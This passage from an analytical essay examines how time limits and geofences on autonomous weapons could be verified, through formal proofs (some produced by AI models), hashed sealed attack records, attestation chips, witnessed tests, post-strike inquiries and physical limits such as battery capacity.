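
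The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. A rounding error can send the program down the wrong branch for one edge of the polygon, and the final answer may then be wrong even if the point is far from the boundary. The army therefore needs software that uses exact fractions, or that reports "uncertain" whenever rounding might have changed the answer, because adding a few metres of margin wouldn't solve the problem. The missile would have to treat "uncertain" as "outside".

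NASA also built Safeguard, a device that keeps a drone inside permitted areas and out of forbidden ones. *SAFEGUARD*, by Dill, Young and Hayhurst, reports that it operates independently of the rest of the drone and enforces rules people set before the flight, including speed and altitude limits. Tech Briefs describes its core functions as formally verified "to guarantee detection of possible perimeter violations".

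That guarantee depends on the position being right, within the error the designers allowed for. But the separate device has a big advantage for weapons, because it avoids the need to prove that a neural network will always recognise a truck, which nobody knows how to do. The network can propose any target, and a much smaller, proven program checks whether the target is inside the fence and the time limit.

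Such proofs used to take a lot of work. The Context's *Opus 4.8 One-Shots an Algorithm With Its Proof* (2026) mentions NASA work from 2021 on a different polygon algorithm, for which people wrote 700 intermediate results by hand. In June 2026 a developer gave a short specification to Anthropic's AI model Opus 4.8. In about eight hours it produced a program that finds where polygons overlap, along with a proof that the program is correct. A human reviewer needs to read only 87 lines. The program uses exact fractions, which avoids the rounding problem but can make it slower.

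Anthropic then did something similar on a far larger scale. Its post *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The post says such work has historically taken years of expert effort. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) notes that the proofs cover compiled code. This matters for a weapon because a compiler can introduce errors when it turns a correct program into machine instructions.

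These proofs show that programs won't crash, which is weaker than showing that they give the right answer. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover particular entry points to each library, inputs under 64 megabytes and a modelled computer. A no-crash proof would still be useful for a timeout, since a frozen program can't check whether time has run out. A geofence test is also tiny compared with most of those libraries, so by late 2026 cost is a poor excuse for an army to leave it unproved.

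Specifying a limit correctly is now harder than proving that a weapon obeys it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec*, a post on a verification company's blog, that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Suppose engineers prove that a missile never strikes more than 20 minutes after activation. If the crew thinks the 20 minutes run from its last look at the target truck, and that look was 40 minutes before activation, the missile can obey its limit and still strike an hour after anyone saw the truck. A proof also won't detect that an officer has entered the wrong coordinates for a geofence.

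### Why a setting is harder to inspect than a component

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons, so inspectors used a radiation detector to tell them apart. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They argue that arms control has relied on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that AI has no equivalent. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* makes the same point about software, which inspectors cannot weigh or count.

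A timeout is especially hard to check by inspection. A missile with a limit of 20 minutes and one with a limit of six hours can have the same parts and weight, and almost identical code. An inspector who reads the limit one day learns little about what it will be the next day, because changing it takes seconds.

The strikes look alike too. If a missile hits a truck 12 minutes after activation, the missile might have had a 20-minute timer, a six-hour timer or no timer. Only a strike after the time limit or outside the fence shows that something went wrong. To recognize such a strike, an outsider would have to know when the weapon started searching and where its fence was.

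Civilian drones made by the Chinese company DJI show how easily such limits change. DJI introduced its geofencing system in 2013 to keep drones away from places such as airports and prisons. From 13 January 2025, owners in the United States could turn the old no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones" by connecting their flight app to the internet and pressing "Update" (DJI, 2025). Pilots now get a warning and decide whether to fly on, even near power plants or the White House, according to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*. DJI had made similar changes in several European countries in 2024.

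DJI announced the change, and pilots still need permission from the aviation authority to fly in those zones. The company argued that the operator should be responsible, and Newsshooter quotes its statement that the system was always "an educational – not an enforcement – tool". But an engineer who took one of these drones apart before and after the update would have found the same motors, battery and receiver, and an army would have no reason to announce such a change.

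Recent research on verifying AI agreements mostly deals with a different problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers rules on large-scale AI development and deployment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on evading checks, and mentions autonomous weapons only as another possible subject for international coordination. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that limits on computing power might be easier to justify for military AI than for AI in general, and want research into whether they would reduce the risks. Such limits might help with some dangers, but a six-hour timer needs no more computing power than a 20-minute one, so evading a time limit could cost nothing.

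### Sealed records of each attack

The best-developed proposal is to check each attack afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann make it in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They assume that nobody can check a weapon's settings in advance, and call it "virtually impossible" to verify that its software has no autonomous option.

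The army would record and keep what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. A "glass box", whose hardware and software are open to everyone, would calculate a *hash* of this record. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one bit of the record, and nobody can reconstruct the record from it. The box would store the hash with the time of the attack command. A second glass box, on the weapon, would store the time the weapon fired.

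Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the hashes periodically. If they later had doubts about an attack, they could ask for the original record, calculate its hash and see whether it matched the one they had collected.

Gubrud and Altmann designed this to show that a person ordered each attack. It would also suit time limits well, because the gap between the two time stamps measures the delay. A console stamp of 14:00 and a weapon stamp of 14:12 would mean a delay of 12 minutes. The army could add the target's position, the fence and the time of the crew's last clear view to the sealed record. The organisation could then check the limits in force during that attack, which is more useful than knowing the setting on the day of an inspection.

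A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the box sealed it. It doesn't prove that the record was true to begin with. A position based on false satellite signals would go into the record as if it were correct, and a determined state might feed the box a staged video. The scheme also can't reveal an attack by a drone that has no glass box. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register all remotely operated weapons, but somebody would still have to find the unregistered ones. (A crater with no matching hash would be a good clue.)

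*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) suggests choosing records at random or when there are grounds for suspicion, such as reactions too fast for a person. Random checks need a fairly large sample. If 10 of 1,000 attacks broke the time limit, opening 50 records would give about a 40% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, the organisation would have to open about 260.

The hashes reveal almost nothing, but the records behind them show how well the army's cameras work and how its crews make decisions. Altmann would therefore delay sharing the records until they no longer affect the fighting, perhaps for months but probably not much more than a year. The delay would protect battle plans, but an army may want to hide a camera's quality for as long as the camera is in service.

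Checking is hardest for weapons that destroy themselves in the attack, as missiles and many drones do. Altmann suggests that such a weapon should send its data to the control station just before it strikes, and says that the rules for this still need work. But jamming may cut the link for the last 40 seconds or 40 minutes of the flight. A timeout matters most on such flights, and the record would end before the timeout took effect. A recorder built to survive the impact might help, but it would be left where the enemy could find it.

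### Signed software and attestation

Another approach uses cryptographic checks in the weapon itself to verify its software. With *signed software*, the weapon's computer runs only programs that carry a valid digital signature. With *attestation*, a protected chip computes a hash of the running program and signs the result. An outsider can then compare that hash with the hash of an approved version.

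Signatures help the army stop a hacker or an impatient crew from installing software without a timeout. They do little to reassure a rival, because the army holds the signing key and can sign a new version with a six-hour limit at any time.

With attestation, a state can prove more. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider putting tamper-resistant processors on AI chips so that states can make verifiable claims about them. Most of the report is about data centres, but it also covers drones. A state might, for example, prove that its drones require a person to be involved or follow certain laws of war.

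Aarne and Petrie call the idea speculative and list several open questions, including how to turn an arms control commitment into a rule that a computer can check. A timeout is much easier to convert than most commitments, because "stop after 1,200 seconds" is already such a rule. It may never be possible to convert a commitment like "respect proportionality".

Their other questions are harder to answer. The army might replace a genuine chip with an unrestricted one when war begins. A rival also needs to know that the chip controls the weapon and isn't sitting beside the computer that does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an earlier part of the same series, also calls this a difficult problem. Showing how the chip connects to the sensor and fuze could reveal a lot about the weapon.

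A separate device like Safeguard might reduce what the army has to show. The army could publish the code of the small program that checks the time and the geofence, along with its proof, and keep the target-recognition software secret. Inspectors would still have to trace the wire from the device to the fuze and check that no second wire bypassed the device.

Aarne and Petrie distinguish between a chip that only reports and one that also enforces a rule. With a reporting chip, a state can stop the reports at any time and then do what it wants. They think reporting could still be stable if both sides want it and either can respond when the other stops. An enforcing chip could block any search longer than 20 minutes, even in wartime. That would be a much stronger promise, but a general might reasonably fear that a rival had found a way to make the chip block everything.

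Devices can also be tampered with at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random sample of perhaps one device in 1,000. If 1,000 devices have been tampered with, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one. But an army that wanted 300 drones without a working timeout would face only a 26% chance of discovery, so inspectors would need a much higher sampling rate for weapons.

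### Witnessed tests

Foreign observers could choose a drone at random from a depot, set its timer to ten minutes and see whether it stops, then send it towards a geofence and see whether it turns. This would check the clock, position estimate, boundary test and stopping action together in the real machine. It would catch a disconnected wire, which a proof of the code would miss.

The more test flights observers see, the more they can conclude about a limit's reliability. If a weapon obeys its limit in 59 tests out of 59, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time under those conditions. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000 with the same confidence, they would need about 3,000 flights without a failure. That many flights might be affordable with a cheap, reusable drone, but not with a cruise missile. The tests would also have to include jamming and false satellite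 signals, because a geofence that works without interference may fail at the front.

BISI's *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* lists exchanges of telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits in flight, among the methods that nuclear treaties relied on. Sharing telemetry from a geofence test, however, would show how sharply a drone can turn and how it copes with jamming, which would be useful to an enemy.

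Even a perfect test applies only to the version and settings tested. Software could also detect a test and comply only then, as Volkswagen's did in laboratory checks of its cars' emissions. A weapon could detect a test from the coordinates of the test range alone.

### Inquiry after a strike

An investigator can look for violations of a limit at the site of a strike without having inspected the weapon beforehand. Craters and wreckage can show where the weapon hit, videos and witnesses may show when, and radar or radio recordings may show when it took off. If an army declared that its drones would stay inside a valley and one destroyed a bus 12 kilometres outside it, the investigator would have strong evidence that the limit failed. That evidence might not show whether someone had changed the geofence, the drone's position estimate was wrong, or the enemy had sent false signals.

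Inquiries expose few technical secrets unless the army has to hand over its records. But they mainly find violations that hurt someone who can report the harm. If a drone with a 20-minute limit searches for five hours and then destroys a tank, it leaves no civilian victims, and few people would investigate.

The investigator also needs to know what the limit was, but can't observe a commander's intentions, and an army may keep its limits secret. Hashes could help with this too. Before launch, the commander could write down the time and area, add a long random number and give the hash of both to a neutral body. If an inquiry followed, the army would reveal the document and the number, and the investigator could use the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten the order. Without the random number, an enemy could calculate the hash of every plausible limit and see which one matched. Devitt's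 advance control directives would be well suited to this method.

Getting permission to investigate may be harder than investigating. Gubrud and Altmann point out that the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions provide for inquiries into suspected violations, and that a monitoring body run by campaigners has become a respected, unofficial verifier of both treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states demand a "challenge inspection", but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nobody has carried one out.

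Governments have also become much less willing to accept independent checks. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. States abandoned the INF Treaty in 2019, and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. States that have let inspections of nuclear missiles lapse seem unlikely to accept inspections of the timers on their drones.

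Perhaps nobody needs to check a timeout or a geofence. Gubrud and Altmann observe that states regularly respect several weapons bans that have no compliance measures, including those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. This is a fair point, but most armies can easily do without those weapons. Letting a weapon search for longer would be useful to them every day of a war, so they would be much more tempted to cheat.

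Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that sealed records, routine inspections and national intelligence should together be enough to verify a ban, partly because intelligence agencies would notice any prohibited activity large enough to matter strategically. That seems plausible for a secret programme to build and test a new kind of weapon, but much less so for lengthening a time limit, which needs no factory or test range.

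### Limits that inspectors could measure

If a number in software is hard to check, states could limit something physical instead. Altmann says banning all armed drones would be the easiest rule to verify, because inspectors can see bomb bays, machine guns and the fittings under a wing that hold weapons. Too many countries already own such drones for a ban to be realistic. He also suggests that states exchange photographs and dimensions of their remotely operated weapons, much as they did with the weights and gun calibres of tanks. Nobody seems to have worked out a similar scheme for time and area limits, but several parts of a weapon could be used for one.

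| Physical limit | What inspectors could measure | What it restricts | How an army could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel or battery | Capacity and rate of use | Total flight time | Fit a larger tank or battery |
| Sensor range | Detection distance in tests | Ground visible at one time | Fly higher or fit a better sensor |
| Self-destruct fuze | Delay and failures in a sample | How long the weapon stays dangerous | Replace or reprogramme the fuze |
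| Unpowered descent | Rate of fall | Search time | Redesign the weapon |

A battery is the simplest example. A drone that uses 600 watts in level flight can stay up for half an hour on a 300 watt-hour battery. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, that battery weighs 1.5 kilograms. An inspector with a scale and a meter could confirm this in minutes without learning anything about the drone's software.

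But the battery limits the whole flight, including the journey to the search area. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone takes 24 minutes to reach an area 40 kilometres away and has six minutes left to search it. If the crew launches it from five kilometres away, it can search for 27 minutes. A battery small enough to prevent the longer search would not get the drone to the more distant area. Battery life is an even poorer substitute for a geofence, since the drone could end up anywhere within 50 kilometres of its launch point, an area of about 7,900 square kilometres.

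Limiting the sensor's field of view helps less than it might appear to, because the drone keeps moving. A drone that sees only a strip of ground 200 metres wide still covers nine square kilometres in those 27 minutes.

Self-destruct fuzes have a long history in mines, and inspectors could test a random sample of them. If a fuze's delay depends on a chemical reaction or a small battery running down, somebody would have to replace a physical component to change it. If a crew can programme an electronic fuze before launch, the delay is another setting, with the same difficulties.

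Weapons like the BONUS shell have the firmest limit in the table. Its submunitions search for less than four seconds because they are falling, and no software update could extend that to an hour. Inspectors could measure the rate of fall, and a state could hardly change it in secret without building a different weapon. This suggests that a treaty could treat such weapons more leniently than drones on verification grounds alone, even though the submunition's sensor selects the vehicle.

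Physical limits reduce an army's flexibility, and an enemy can use them to work out how long it has to hide. They work only as rough outer limits. A half-hour battery won't stop a drone from spending six minutes over a crowded market. Armies can get round most physical limits, but usually with more effort than changing a software setting. To double its drones' flight time, an army has to buy, store and fit thousands of larger batteries, which an inspector may find.
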